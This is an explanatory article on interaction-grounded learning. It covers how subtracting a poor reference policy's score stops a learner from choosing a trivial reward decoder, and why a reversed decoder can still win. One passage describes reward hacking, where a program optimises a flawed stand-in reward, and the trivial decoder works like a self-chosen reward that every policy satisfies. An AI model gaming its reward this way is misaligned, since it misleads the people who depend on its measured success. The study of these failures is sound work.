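# Learning a Policy and a Reward Function Together by Contrast with a Poor Reference Policy

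## What is being learned when no reward is given?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the action, and shifts towards actions that score well. In interaction-grounded learning, nobody supplies the reward. The program still observes how the world reacts to its actions, but it has to learn both how to act and which reactions mean that it acted well.

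*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), by Tengyang Xie and colleagues, gave this setting its name and starts from a prosthetic arm adapting to its user's signals. For example, the user might want to pick up a cup, and electrodes on the scalp record how the brain responds when the arm moves. The brain responds differently to right and wrong movements, so the recording holds some evidence of whether each movement succeeded. But the recording is a list of voltages that nobody has labelled "right" or "wrong".

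Engineers normally solve this problem by labelling some signals first. When a person watches a machine make a mistake, an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of voltages on the scalp) shows a characteristic wave, called the error-related potential, within about half a second. Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, used this wave to teach a real robot arm. Each of their twelve volunteers first watched around 350 movements towards known targets, a fifth of them deliberately wrong. Because the experimenters knew which movements were wrong, they could fit a classifier to the signals. This training phase took 25 minutes on average. The arm then began to learn, using the classifier's output as its reward. The output was correct for about 74% of movements, which was enough for the arm to reach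 nearly 13 targets in a run of 100 actions, compared with a little over two for random movement.

Ten years later, this work still relies on labels. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated arm to carry a can past obstacles. A neural network used EEG to estimate the probability that the observer saw an error, and the reward was one minus that probability. Kim had first trained the network on labelled recordings. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained the network for each person on recordings from eleven other people. A new user therefore needs no calibration session, but other people still had to complete one. Both studies added the brain signal to an ordinary reward for completing the task.

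A few researchers had already tried to do without labels. In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (2015), by Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, eight people watched a cursor move about a grid of 25 squares towards a goal known to them but not given to the program. Each guess about the goal implies which past moves were right or wrong, and this labels the brain signals. The program compared the guesses and favoured the goal whose labels sorted the signals most consistently. It needed an average of 165 moves to reach its first target and about 60 for each later one. In 500 moves, it reached an average of 6.9 correct targets and 1.5 incorrect ones per user. The method relies on a short list of possible goals and on information about which moves lead towards each, whereas interaction-grounded learning assumes no such list.

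### One round of the problem

The setting breaks the interaction into separate rounds, each of which runs as follows.

1. The environment presents a context, written x. For the arm this would be the user's control signals. Contexts come at random from a distribution that the learner does not know.
2. The learner chooses an action a from a finite list of K actions. It chooses by its policy π, a rule that gives the probability π(a | x) of each action in each context.
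3. The environment generates a latent reward r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. "Latent" means hidden: the learner never observes r, either now or later. The reward may be partly a matter of chance, so that the same action in the same context succeeds on some occasions and fails on others.
4. The environment returns feedback y, for instance the EEG recording. The learner stores the triple (x, a, y) and the next round begins.

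The feedback y can take almost any form, as long as it carries some information about the reward r. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, mention comments on review sites and follow-up questions that show a search assistant whether its answer satisfied the user. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, give the limiting case where this condition fails. If the feedback only repeats the context and the action, the learner gains nothing from it, and no method can work out which actions succeed.

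The original version of the setting makes a strong assumption about that trace, called full conditional independence. Once the latent reward is fixed, the feedback carries no further information about the context or the action. An arm user's brain would have to respond to every mistaken movement in the same way, up to random variation. Real brains may well not do this, which motivated several later papers, but the assumption makes the basic problem much easier to state.

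The discussion from here on relies mainly on two averages. The first is the true value of a policy, V(π), which is its average latent reward over the contexts that occur and the actions the policy picks. A policy with a true value of 0.8 succeeds four times in five. The learner is supposed to maximize this value but cannot observe it.

The learner can guess the hidden reward r from the feedback y. It does this with a reward decoder ψ, a function that takes y and returns an estimate of the probability that r was 1. When a policy π chooses the actions, its true value is the average reward, V(π) = E[r], and its decoded value is the average output of the decoder, V(π, ψ) = E[ψ(y)], where E stands for the average. The two values agree if the decoder recovers r correctly from every y, but otherwise the decoded value may have little to do with the policy's actual success.

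### Digits in place of brain signals

In a simple example from *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, the context is an image of a handwritten digit, and the action is one of the ten possible labels. As feedback, the learner receives an image of a "1" if the label is right and an image of a "0" if it is wrong.

A human reader understands the setup at once, but the learner receives only a grid of pixel values. One handwritten "1" differs from the next, so the learner must discover even that the reactions fall into two groups. Nothing attached to the images marks the "1" as a favorable reaction. The learner would face the same problem if the experimenters had swapped the two digits or used images of cats and dogs.

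The same task can illustrate the two better-known settings on either side of this one. In supervised learning, which is used to train most image classifiers, the learner receives the correct answer and so knows how every possible label would have fared. In a contextual bandit, it learns only the reward of the action it chose. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that picks an advertisement for each visitor and finds out whether the visitor clicked on it, but gets no information about the advertisements it didn't show. Similarly, a doctor sees how a patient fares on the treatment given, but not how the patient would have fared on another.

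| Setting | What the learner observes after acting | After labelling a "7" as a "3" |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The correct answer, and so the reward of every action | The label "7" |
| Contextual bandit | The reward of the chosen action only | The number 0, known to mean failure |
| Interaction-grounded learning | Feedback on the chosen action, with no reward | A picture of a "0", of unknown meaning |

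A bandit learner can at least rule out "3", but an interaction-grounded learner can't until it can roughly interpret the feedback picture. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) points out that the problem would become a contextual bandit again if the learner were given the reward, and that a good decoder would do nearly as well, because standard bandit algorithms could then find the policy. The hard part is therefore learning the decoder, which has to come from the same unlabelled rounds as everything else.

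### Judging a policy, and judging it from old data

Researchers often measure a learner by its regret, which *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) defines as the expected total latent reward of the best policy over T rounds minus that of the learner. If the best policy in the digit task never errs, a learner that guesses at random for 1,000 rounds has a regret of about 900, because it gets about 100 labels right. If a learner improves quickly enough, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Researchers use regret to analyse the algorithm, but the learner cannot calculate its own regret because the rewards are hidden from it.

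A separate tool, importance weighting, answers a practical question: how good would a policy be, if the only data come from a different one? Collecting fresh data for every candidate policy would be slow, and with a human user it would be exhausting. The remedy is to count each recorded round more or less heavily, according to how much likelier the new policy was to take the recorded action than the old policy was. Writing μ for the old policy and n for the number of recorded rounds, the estimate in an ordinary bandit is

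V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ [π(aₖ | xₖ) / μ(aₖ | xₖ)] · rₖ

where the sum runs over the rounds k = 1 to n.

Suppose the old policy guessed digits uniformly at random for 1,000 rounds, and the new policy always picks the same label for a given image. The random guess matches the new policy's label in roughly 100 of those rounds. Those rounds get a weight of 10 (the new policy's probability of 1 divided by the old policy's 1/10), and the rest get zero. If 80 of the 100 were successes, the new policy's estimated success rate is 80 × 10 / 1,000, or 0.8.

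The old policy must have given some probability to every action that the new one might take, otherwise the data will contain no record of some of the new policy's behaviour. Dudík and colleagues stress that the estimate can vary widely from one data set to another, especially when the old policy rarely took the actions that the new one favours. In the example, the estimate depends on only a tenth of the data.

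Interaction-grounded learning has no rₖ to put into the formula, so the decoder's output ψ(yₖ) replaces it. The formula then estimates the decoded value V(π, ψ) instead of V(π). One batch of recorded rounds is enough to estimate this value for any policy and any decoder.

### The trivial reward

The learner can't simply search over all pairs of a policy and a decoder and keep the pair with the highest decoded value. The digit task shows how this fails. The table assumes that the "correct" decoder reads the feedback pictures perfectly, giving 1 for a "1" and 0 for a "0".

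| Policy | Decoder | True value V(π) | Decoded value V(π, ψ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | Correct | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random guessing | Correct | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random guessing | Always outputs 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Always wrong | Always outputs 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A decoder that outputs 1 for every picture gives every policy a decoded value of exactly 1. No decoder can output more than 1, so no pair of policy and decoder can score higher. A flawless policy with the correct decoder would only tie, and an imperfect policy with the correct decoder would score lower than random guessing with the constant decoder. The constant decoder is a trivial reward (some papers call it degenerate) because it cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

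The problem is the quantity the plan maximises. Raising the decoder's output for every picture increases the score immediately and requires no knowledge of digits, while improving the policy requires learning to recognise them. More data would not help, because the table uses exact averages and the trivial pair still wins. Banning the decoder that always outputs 1 would not help either, because a decoder that outputs 0.99 for every picture is just as useless and still beats the honest pair in the first row.

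In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues use "reward hacking" for a related failure, in which a program optimises an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and so does badly by the true reward. The stand-in is supplied by someone else. For large models, developers build it from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In interaction-grounded learning, the learner itself chooses the reward function, so it can pick one that every policy satisfies without having to find a flaw in anyone else's.

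*Interaction-Grounded Learning* proposes subtracting the decoded value of a policy already known to be poor from the decoded value of each pair of policy and reward function.

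## Why does subtracting a poor policy's score rule out trivial rewards?

In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford, Mineiro and Momennejad have the learner choose a policy π and a decoder ψ together, so as to maximise

V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ)

Here π_bad is the reference policy, which the designers know earns little latent reward. In the digit task, it can be random guessing, which is right only one time in ten. Xie and colleagues call the reference policy π_base in their 2022 follow-up, but the objective is the same.

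The same decoder scores both policies. If it gives every reaction a high score, both terms rise together and the difference between them does not increase. The learner needs feedback from rounds in which the reference policy acted, but not that policy's success rate.

A few lines of algebra show that the objective is a product of two factors, one for the policy and one for the decoder.

### The objective as a product

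The derivation assumes full conditional independence, meaning that the feedback depends only on the latent reward, so P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | r). Hu and colleagues state the same condition using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the feedback and the context-action pair, given the reward, must be zero.

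The feedback may still vary from round to round, as the handwritten digits do. The assumption requires only that the environment draws the feedback images from one pool after every success and from another after every failure, regardless of which digit the learner saw and which label it chose.

The decoder's average output is m₁ when the latent reward is 1 and m₀ when the latent reward is 0. The decoder gap is Δψ = m₁ − m₀. A subscript π means that π chooses the actions.

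1. Every round ends in success or failure, so the decoded value splits into two parts: V(π, ψ) = P_π(r = 1) · E_π[ψ(y) | r = 1] + P_π(r = 0) · E_π[ψ(y) | r = 0].
2. The reward is either 0 or 1, so the probability of success equals the average reward: P_π(r = 1) = V(π) and P_π(r = 0) = 1 − V(π).
3. This step uses full conditional independence. In general, E_π[ψ(y) | r = 1] could change with the policy, because different policies succeed in different contexts and with different actions. Under the assumption, the average output after a success is m₁ for every context and action, and therefore for every mixture of them. The average after a failure is likewise m₀. So V(π, ψ) = V(π) · m₁ + (1 − V(π)) · m₀ = m₀ + V(π) · Δψ.
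4. The same reasoning applies to the reference policy, with the same m₀ and the same gap: V(π_bad, ψ) = m₀ + V(π_bad) · Δψ.
5. Subtracting cancels m₀ and leaves V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ.

The left side contains only quantities that the learner can estimate from feedback. The right side contains the true values, which it never observes.

For any single decoder, step 3 needs slightly less than the full assumption. The decoder's average output after a success must be the same for all contexts and actions, and so must its average output after a failure. The feedback may still vary in ways that the decoder ignores. But the learner searches over many decoders, and the full assumption covers all of them.

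Zhang and colleagues call the full assumption unrealistic in many settings, since equally satisfied users of a recommender system respond differently. The objective can also fail when the feedback reveals the action. In a ten-action example by Xie and colleagues, a perfect policy scores zero with every decoder that uses only the feedback.

### Why leniency stops paying

Suppose there are ten actions, the learned policy is right 80% of the time and the reference policy is right 10% of the time. An imperfect decoder averages 0.9 on success and 0.2 on failure. The learned policy's decoded value is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the reference policy's is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The difference is 0.49, which equals the learned policy's advantage (0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7) multiplied by the decoder gap (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7).

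The table compares this pair with some others. The reference policy is the same throughout.

| Policy | Decoder's average on success / failure | Decoded value | Reference's decoded value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Right 80% of the time | 1 / 1 (always outputs 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 1 / 1 (always outputs 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
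| The reference itself | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Right 80% of the time | 1 / 0 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Without subtraction, the decoder that always outputs 1 gets the highest score, a decoded value of 1.00. With subtraction, it scores exactly zero for any policy, because it gives the poor policy the same value. A decoder that always outputs 0.99 also scores zero, so we don't need to list forbidden decoders.

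Step 3 shows why the learner had an incentive to reward failure. Without subtraction, it maximises V(π) · m₁ + (1 − V(π)) · m₀. Raising m₀, the average reward for failure, increases this sum for any policy that ever fails. Suppose the decoder in the first row averages 0.3 on failure instead of 0.2. The learned policy's decoded value rises from 0.76 to 0.78, but the reference policy's rises from 0.27 to 0.36 because it fails far more often. The difference therefore falls from 0.49 to 0.42.

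The fifth row shows a milder version of the same cancellation. Its decoder's outputs are all 0.1 lower than those in the first row, but the difference is still 0.49. Shifting every output by the same amount never changes the difference, as long as the outputs stay between 0 and 1.

Subtracting the reference policy's score matters only when comparing decoders. With the decoder fixed, the reference's decoded value is a constant, so subtracting it from every candidate policy's value leaves their order unchanged. For a fixed policy that beats the reference, the objective is highest for the decoder with the largest gap between success and failure. For a fixed decoder with a positive gap, the objective is highest for the policy with the highest true value. When both conditions hold, the highest score therefore goes to the best available policy paired with the decoder that best separates success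 from failure.

So a mediocre decoder is good enough to rank policies, at least with unlimited data. There is some evidence for this from language models. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied training in which an automatic checker rewards a model's answers but makes mistakes. They define J as the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is the decoder gap of a decoder that outputs only 0 or 1. In their mathematical model, accuracy rises towards its maximum when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and collapses when J is negative. A smaller positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy. They then trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs while corrupting its rewards, and the change from improvement to decline came at J = 0, as predicted.

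*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses algebra much like that in step 3. If the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the average reward is a constant plus J times the true reward. The training method removes the constant by comparing each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same question. Developers supply that checker, so the model being trained can't change it. In interaction-grounded learning, however, the learner picks the decoder and can raise the constant at will, so removing it is essential.

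### What changes with limited data

The algebra concerns exact averages. With a limited number of rounds, the ranking of policies is easier to see when the decoder's average outputs on success and failure are further apart. Take two policies with true values of 0.8 and 0.7, and consider decoders that output only 0 or 1. If a decoder averages 0.9 on success and 0.2 on failure, the policies' decoded values differ by 0.07. If it averages 0.55 and 0.45, they differ by only 0.01. For the difference to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of its chance error), each policy needs about 320 fresh rounds with the first decoder and about 20,000 with the second.

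Limited data can also give a constant decoder a small nonzero score. In the earlier importance-weighting example, about 100 of the 1,000 random guesses should match the new policy's label, each with a weight of 10. If 109 happen to match, the decoder that always outputs 1 gives the new policy an estimated value of 1.09 and the reference policy 1.00, so the trivial pair scores 0.09. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of rounds removes this error, because the weighted average of a constant is that constant.

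The product also makes learning hard to start. A policy that is right 15% of the time beats random guessing by only 0.05, so even a perfect decoder scores no more than 0.05 with it. Good and bad decoders then have nearly the same score, and chance can easily reverse their order. The policy has to improve a little before the data provide much information about the decoder, but it can't reliably improve until the decoder is roughly right.

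### Two batches of unlabelled reactions

The learner could instead sort the feedback into two clusters by appearance and treat one as success. This might work for clean images of "0" and "1", but the most obvious division in other data may have nothing to do with reward. Brain recordings, for instance, might cluster by how tired the user was.

Comparing two policies avoids the problem. Under full conditional independence, the feedback from any policy is a mixture of success reactions and failure reactions, and a better policy only changes the proportions. Taking the difference between the two mixtures gives

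P_π(y) − P_bad(y) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) × (P(y | r = 1) − P(y | r = 0))

where P_π(y) is the probability of seeing feedback y when π acts. If π beats the reference, then any reaction that becomes more common under π is more typical of success than of failure. Multiplying both sides by ψ(y) and adding up over all possible y gives the earlier product again.

This relationship was known before the term "interaction-grounded learning" existed. In *Clustering Unclustered Data*, du Plessis and Sugiyama (2013) considered two sets of unlabelled examples that contain the same two classes in different proportions. They looked for a function, bounded between −1 and 1, whose average differs as much as possible between the sets. They then assigned one label to examples where the function is positive and the other label where it is negative.

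The experiments used pairs of sets with 40 examples each, one with 20% of its examples from the positive class and the other with 80%. On the *australian* benchmark, the method mislabelled about 14% of examples on average, compared with 27% for k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Clustering can fail because a single class can form two separate clusters. In the thyroid data, for example, the "diseased" class includes patients with overactive thyroids and patients with underactive ones. The proportions of healthy and diseased patients in the two sets can still be used to identify which examples belong together.

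The learner's problem differs from the one in that study because the study's sets had fixed proportions, whereas a learner changes the proportions as it changes its policy. A learner also has to know which reactions mean success, but du Plessis and Sugiyama separated the classes without identifying which was which.

A proof in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) helps to show why feedback from one policy is too little. There is no general way to estimate a classifier's error rate without bias from a single unlabelled set, even if the proportion of positive examples is known. Two sets with different proportions are enough if both proportions are known, along with the proportion in the population where the classifier will be used.

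An interaction-grounded learner has the two sets but doesn't know those proportions, because they are the true values of its policies. It can therefore estimate the product but not the separate factors. A score of 0.49 could come from an advantage of 0.7 and a gap of 0.7, or from an advantage of 0.49 and a perfect decoder, which has a gap of 1. But because the gap can't exceed 1, a policy with an exact score of 0.49 must beat the reference by at least 0.49 if the gap is positive.

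### The bound on the decoder

That last inference depends on the decoder's outputs staying between 0 and 1, which subtraction does not enforce. If the outputs could run from 0 to 10, the learner could multiply a decoder's outputs by ten and turn a score of 0.49 into 4.9 without learning anything. With no bound, it could increase the score forever.

Once the bound is in place, the feedback limits how large the gap can be. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) discusses distances between two probability distributions defined as the largest possible difference between a function's averages under each. For functions bounded between −1 and 1, this is the total variation distance. A decoder's range is half as wide, so its largest possible gap is half that distance. This largest gap is 0 if success and failure produce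 identical feedback and 1 if they never produce the same feedback.

Suppose a user can only smile, look blank or frown. The probabilities of these reactions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after a success, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after a failure. Only a smile is more likely after a success, so the decoder with the largest gap outputs 1 for a smile and 0 for anything else. Its gap is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and collecting more data cannot raise this maximum.

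This decoder outputs 1 for every smile, even though only 40% of smiles follow a success when the actions come from a policy that is right 10% of the time. Its output is therefore not an estimate of the probability of success, which is how a decoder's output is usually understood. A decoder that gave the correct probability for each reaction would have a gap of about 0.18. Extreme outputs score higher on the objective because they widen the gap, which is largest when the outputs are at the ends of the permitted range.

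The size of the gap is a poor measure of accuracy when decoders differ only in scale. Halving every output of the smile decoder halves its gap, but it also halves the chance variation in the outputs, so the policies are no harder to rank.

Noise in the feedback is a more serious limit. Hu and colleagues point out that signals such as brain recordings are often very noisy. If the noise doesn't depend on the context or the action, full conditional independence can still hold, and the product then remains valid. But success and failure become harder to tell apart, so the largest available gap shrinks. If the noise varies with the context or the action, step 3 may fail.

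### What subtraction cannot settle

The method needs at least one policy that beats the reference and at least one decoder with a non-zero gap. If each feedback signal is equally likely after success and failure, every decoder has a gap of zero, so every pair scores zero. Every pair also scores zero if all the available policies have the same true value as the reference. In both cases, subtraction stops the trivial reward from winning, but all pairs tie, so the scores can't distinguish a good pair from a useless one. The learner must also be able to represent a useful decoder. For example, a very simple function of the pixels may be unable to separate a "1" from a "0" even though the images differ clearly.

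A harder problem remains even when both conditions hold. In the reversed solution, the decoder swaps success and failure and the policy does worse than the reference. The score can then be positive because it is the product of two negative numbers. For example, replacing each output ψ(y) of the decoder in the worked example with 1 − ψ(y) gives an average of 0.1 on success and 0.8 on failure, a gap of −0.7. A policy that is always wrong has an advantage of 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 over the reference, so the score is (−0.1) × (−0.7) = 0.07.

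Xie and colleagues explain why no method using the same feedback can remove this ambiguity. Every environment has a counterpart in which successes become failures and the reactions swap meanings, and the learner would observe exactly the same contexts, actions and feedback in both. In the example, the intended pair still scores higher, 0.49 to 0.07, but that result depends on how poor the reference policy is compared with the best available policy.

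## What must be known about the reference policy?

Subtraction works only if the designers are right that the reference policy is poor. The learner can't check this from its own data. Xie and colleagues gave two examples in 2022 that explain why some knowledge has to come from outside that data.

### Feedback that repeats what the learner already has

Suppose that in the digit task the feedback consists of the picture the learner has just seen and the label it has just chosen. A perfect decoder exists, because anyone who can read digits could work out the reward by checking whether the label matches the picture. But the learner already had both the picture and the label, so the feedback gives it no new information.

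If the rule for success changes so that the winning label is one higher than the digit shown (and 0 for a 9), the best policy is completely different, but every recorded triple of context, action and feedback stays the same. An algorithm that learned to name the digits under the old rule would therefore do so again under the new one, and would never succeed. Xie and colleagues make the general point that whenever the learner has at least two policies to choose from, any environment in which an algorithm succeeds has a counterpart with the same observable data in which it fails.

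So besides feedback that contains the reward, the learner needs an assumption about how the reward shapes the feedback. Full conditional independence is one such assumption. It rules out this example, where the feedback changes with the picture and the label even when the reward stays the same, but it does not rule out the next example.

### Two tasks with the same data and opposite rewards

The table sets the digit task beside its mirrored counterpart, in which success and failure change places.

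| | Original task | Mirrored task |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Choosing the right label | Choosing any wrong label |
| Feedback after the right label | A picture of a "1" | A picture of a "1" |
| Feedback after a wrong label | A picture of a "0" | A picture of a "0" |
| True value of a policy that names 95% of digits correctly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| True value of random guessing | 0.10 | 0.90 |

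Full conditional independence holds in both tasks, and only the pairing of pictures with rewards changes. (As printed, the example in the 2022 paper keeps the feedback for each reward the same in both environments, but the data match only if the two rewards exchange their feedback.)

Every policy's true values in the two tasks add up to 1. Since the data are identical, a learner behaves the same way in both, so its average true value across the pair is always 0.5. No better algorithm or additional data can improve that average.

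Xie and colleagues point out that this ambiguity matters in interaction-grounded learning because the hidden states are the rewards, so exchanging their names reverses the ranking of the policies. The ambiguity would be harmless in some other branches of reinforcement learning. For example, if the hidden state is which of two rooms a robot is in, it doesn't matter which room the program calls A and which it calls B.

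Comparing policies can't separate the mirrored tasks, because their triples are identical, but it can resolve some other ambiguities. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* describes ten versions of the digit task, one for each digit. In version 3, for instance, a right label brings a picture of a "3" and a wrong label brings a picture of one of the other nine digits, chosen at random. If the learner guesses at random, each digit makes up a tenth of the feedback in all ten versions. A method that sorts the feedback pictures without looking at the contexts and actions must therefore choose the same decoder for every version, and in at least one version that decoder will rate success no higher than failure. Knowing that random guessing is right one time in ten doesn't help, because every digit appears that often. But the full triples show which picture follows which label, so they differ between versions,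 and *Interaction-Grounded Learning* can tell the versions apart by comparing policies.

### One fact is enough to separate the pair

In the last row of the table, random guessing succeeds 10% of the time in the original task and 90% of the time in the mirrored one. Anyone who knows that random guessing usually fails can therefore rule out the mirrored task.

A reference known to be good would work equally well for this purpose. Xie and colleagues (2022) state a condition for each action separately that allows either kind, as long as the policy's success rate is some distance from one half and the designers know whether it is above or below. They note that a policy is useless if its reward is either 0 or 1 and nobody knows which. A policy that succeeds exactly half the time is also useless, because it has the same true value in both tasks.

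The required knowledge can come from very few labels. Suppose someone labelled three rounds of random guessing as successes or failures, and the learner took the majority as typical. If random guessing succeeded 10% of the time under one candidate task and 90% under the other, the majority would identify the correct task about 97% of the time. If the rates were 45% and 55%, the same reliability would take about 360 labelled rounds.

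Other objectives need this knowledge too. Hu and colleagues choose a decoder by measuring how much information its decoded rewards share with the other variables. This measure stays the same if every 0 and 1 are swapped, so they found that a decoder and its opposite can both be optimal. They choose between the two by assuming that the policy that gathered the data has a low true value. Zhang and colleagues, who allow different users to react differently, repeated in 2024 that learning is impossible unless something breaks the symmetry between the two rewards. Their 2026 extension to multi-step decisions keeps an assumption that breaks this symmetry.

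These methods use the knowledge in a separate step, which the learner needs to choose between a decoder and its opposite when the two tie exactly. Subtraction uses it in the score, because the reference policy determines which of the two scores higher.

### The two peaks of the objective

The objective has two peaks because the reversed solution also makes the product (V(π) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ positive. One peak pairs the best available policy with the decoder that has the largest gap, and the other pairs the worst available policy with the most thoroughly reversed decoder. A learner that improves its score in small steps can't easily cross from one peak to the other, because one of the factors has to pass through zero on the way, which brings the score down to zero.

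The reversed peak can also score higher at the start. Against random guessing in the digit task, a policy that is right 15% of the time scores at most 0.05, while a policy that is always wrong scores 0.10 with the exact reverse of a perfect decoder. Seeking success scores higher only once the policy is right more than 20% of the time. Being wrong on purpose is also easier than being right, since even a crude classifier can usually pick a digit that a picture doesn't show.

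This may help to explain why training by small steps often settled on the reversed solution in the digit experiments of *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, which then needed restarts and a correction for reversed decoders. But those remedies can only recover the intended solution if there is some reason to prefer it, which the paper's second assumption provides.

### The identifiability assumption

A problem is identifiable if the available data, together with the assumptions, single out one answer. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* assumes that there is some number η greater than zero for which

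(V(π\*) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ\* ≥ V(π_bad) + η

Here π\* is the best available policy and Δψ\* is the largest gap of any available decoder. The left side is the height of the intended peak. The right side comes from the highest score a reversed pair could have.

1. In a reversed pair, both factors are negative. Its score is therefore the amount by which the policy falls short of the reference, V(π_bad) − V(π), multiplied by the size of the decoder's negative gap.
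2. No policy can succeed less than 0% of the time, so the shortfall is at most V(π_bad).
3. The decoder's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so its gap can't be lower than −1, and the size of the gap is at most 1.
4. A reversed pair therefore scores at most V(π_bad) × 1 = V(π_bad).

If the assumption holds, the intended peak is higher than every reversed pair by at least η.

The margin η matters because the learner has only estimates of the scores. With exact averages, any positive margin would be enough. Suppose each estimated score is within ε of the exact one. The learner picks the pair with the highest estimate, and that pair's exact score is at most 2ε below the intended peak. If 2ε is less than η, the chosen pair still has an exact score above V(π_bad), which no reversed pair can reach. Chance errors shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so half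 the margin requires about four times as much data.

The same bound lets the designers check a result afterwards. In the earlier example, the learned policy and its decoder scored 0.49 against a reference that was right 10% of the time. A reversed pair could have scored no more than 0.10, so the learner must have found the right direction, unless chance error accounts for the other 0.39. This check requires only an upper limit on the reference's success rate, but the limit has to be reasonably tight. If the designers knew only that the reference succeeded less than half the time, a score of 0.49 would not rule out a reversed pair.

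### How poor is poor enough?

In the simplest case, each context has one right action, there is a perfect decoder and its reverse, and policies can be always right or always wrong. A reference that chooses at random among K actions succeeds 1/K of the time, so the intended pair scores 1 − 1/K and the reversed pair scores 1/K. In the last row of the table, the reference instead succeeds 60% of the time.

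| Reference policy | Its true value | Intended pair's score | Reversed pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice between 2 actions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random choice among 3 actions | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Random choice among 10 actions | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A policy that succeeds 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With two actions the scores tie, so they give the learner no basis for choosing success over failure. A random reference over two actions can never satisfy the identifiability assumption, even if some contexts have two right actions or none. The reference picks the same action as the best policy at least half the time on average, so its true value is at least half of V(π\*). The best policy's advantage over the reference is then at most V(π\*)/2, which is no more than V(π_bad), and an imperfect decoder only makes the score smaller. For personal feedback, Zhang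 and colleagues require successful actions to be sparse in every context, which also excludes two actions with one right answer.

The problem arises because the reference policy chooses at random, and a different reference could fix it. Suppose the learner must answer "yes" or "no", and the designers know that "yes" is right only 20% of the time. If the reference always answers "yes", the intended pair scores 0.8 and the reversed pair scores 0.2.

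In the last row, the reversed pair beats the correct one. Consider a website that shows each visitor one of five articles, three of which the visitor would like. Random choice succeeds 60% of the time, so the designers would be wrong to use it as a poor reference. The reversed pair scores 0.6 and the correct pair 0.4, so the learner settles on a policy that shows people only articles they dislike, with a decoder that interprets their annoyance as approval. The mistake would not show in the score, because the same data would make this the correct answer in a task where annoying people counts as success.

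When perfect success and perfect failure are both within reach, as in this table, the objective in effect treats the rarer outcome under the reference policy as success. This is a reasonable guess for digit labels, but it can be wrong for people's reactions. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) studied recommendations on a working commercial system. Its method uses a different objective, but the two-outcome form also relies on success being rare. On the commercial data, it sometimes maximised obviously negative reactions. Maghakian and colleagues explain that people ignore most recommendations, so strong dislike can be as hard to provoke as strong approval, and a learner looking for a rare reaction may find either one.

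Noise in the feedback makes the identifiability assumption stricter still. With a perfect decoder, the reference must succeed less than half as often as the best policy. If the largest gap is 0.5, as with the user who smiles, looks blank or frowns, the reference must succeed less than a third as often. If the best policy is right 80% of the time, the reference must then be right less than about 27% of the time, which rules out choosing at random among three actions.

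### The assumption asks for more than the method needs

That last requirement is stronger than necessary. The derivation allowed for a reversed pair made up of a policy that always fails and a decoder with a gap of −1, but the learner may lack such a policy or such a decoder. If noisy feedback makes the best available decoder imperfect, its reverse is imperfect too.

A more exact comparison is easy when the set of decoders contains the reverse of each of its members, so that 1 − ψ is available whenever ψ is. The decoders in the digit experiments had this property, because changing the sign of all their parameters reversed them. The most negative gap available is then −Δψ\*, and the two peaks have these heights:

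- intended peak: (V(π\*) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ\*
- reversed peak: (V(π_bad) − V(worst policy)) × Δψ\*

The factor Δψ\* is the same in both, so as long as it isn't zero, it has no effect on which peak is higher. The intended pair wins whenever

V(π\*) − V(π_bad) > V(π_bad) − V(worst policy)

The reference policy has to be closer to the worst available policy than to the best one. This condition follows from the product formula, although the 2021 paper states only the stronger assumption.

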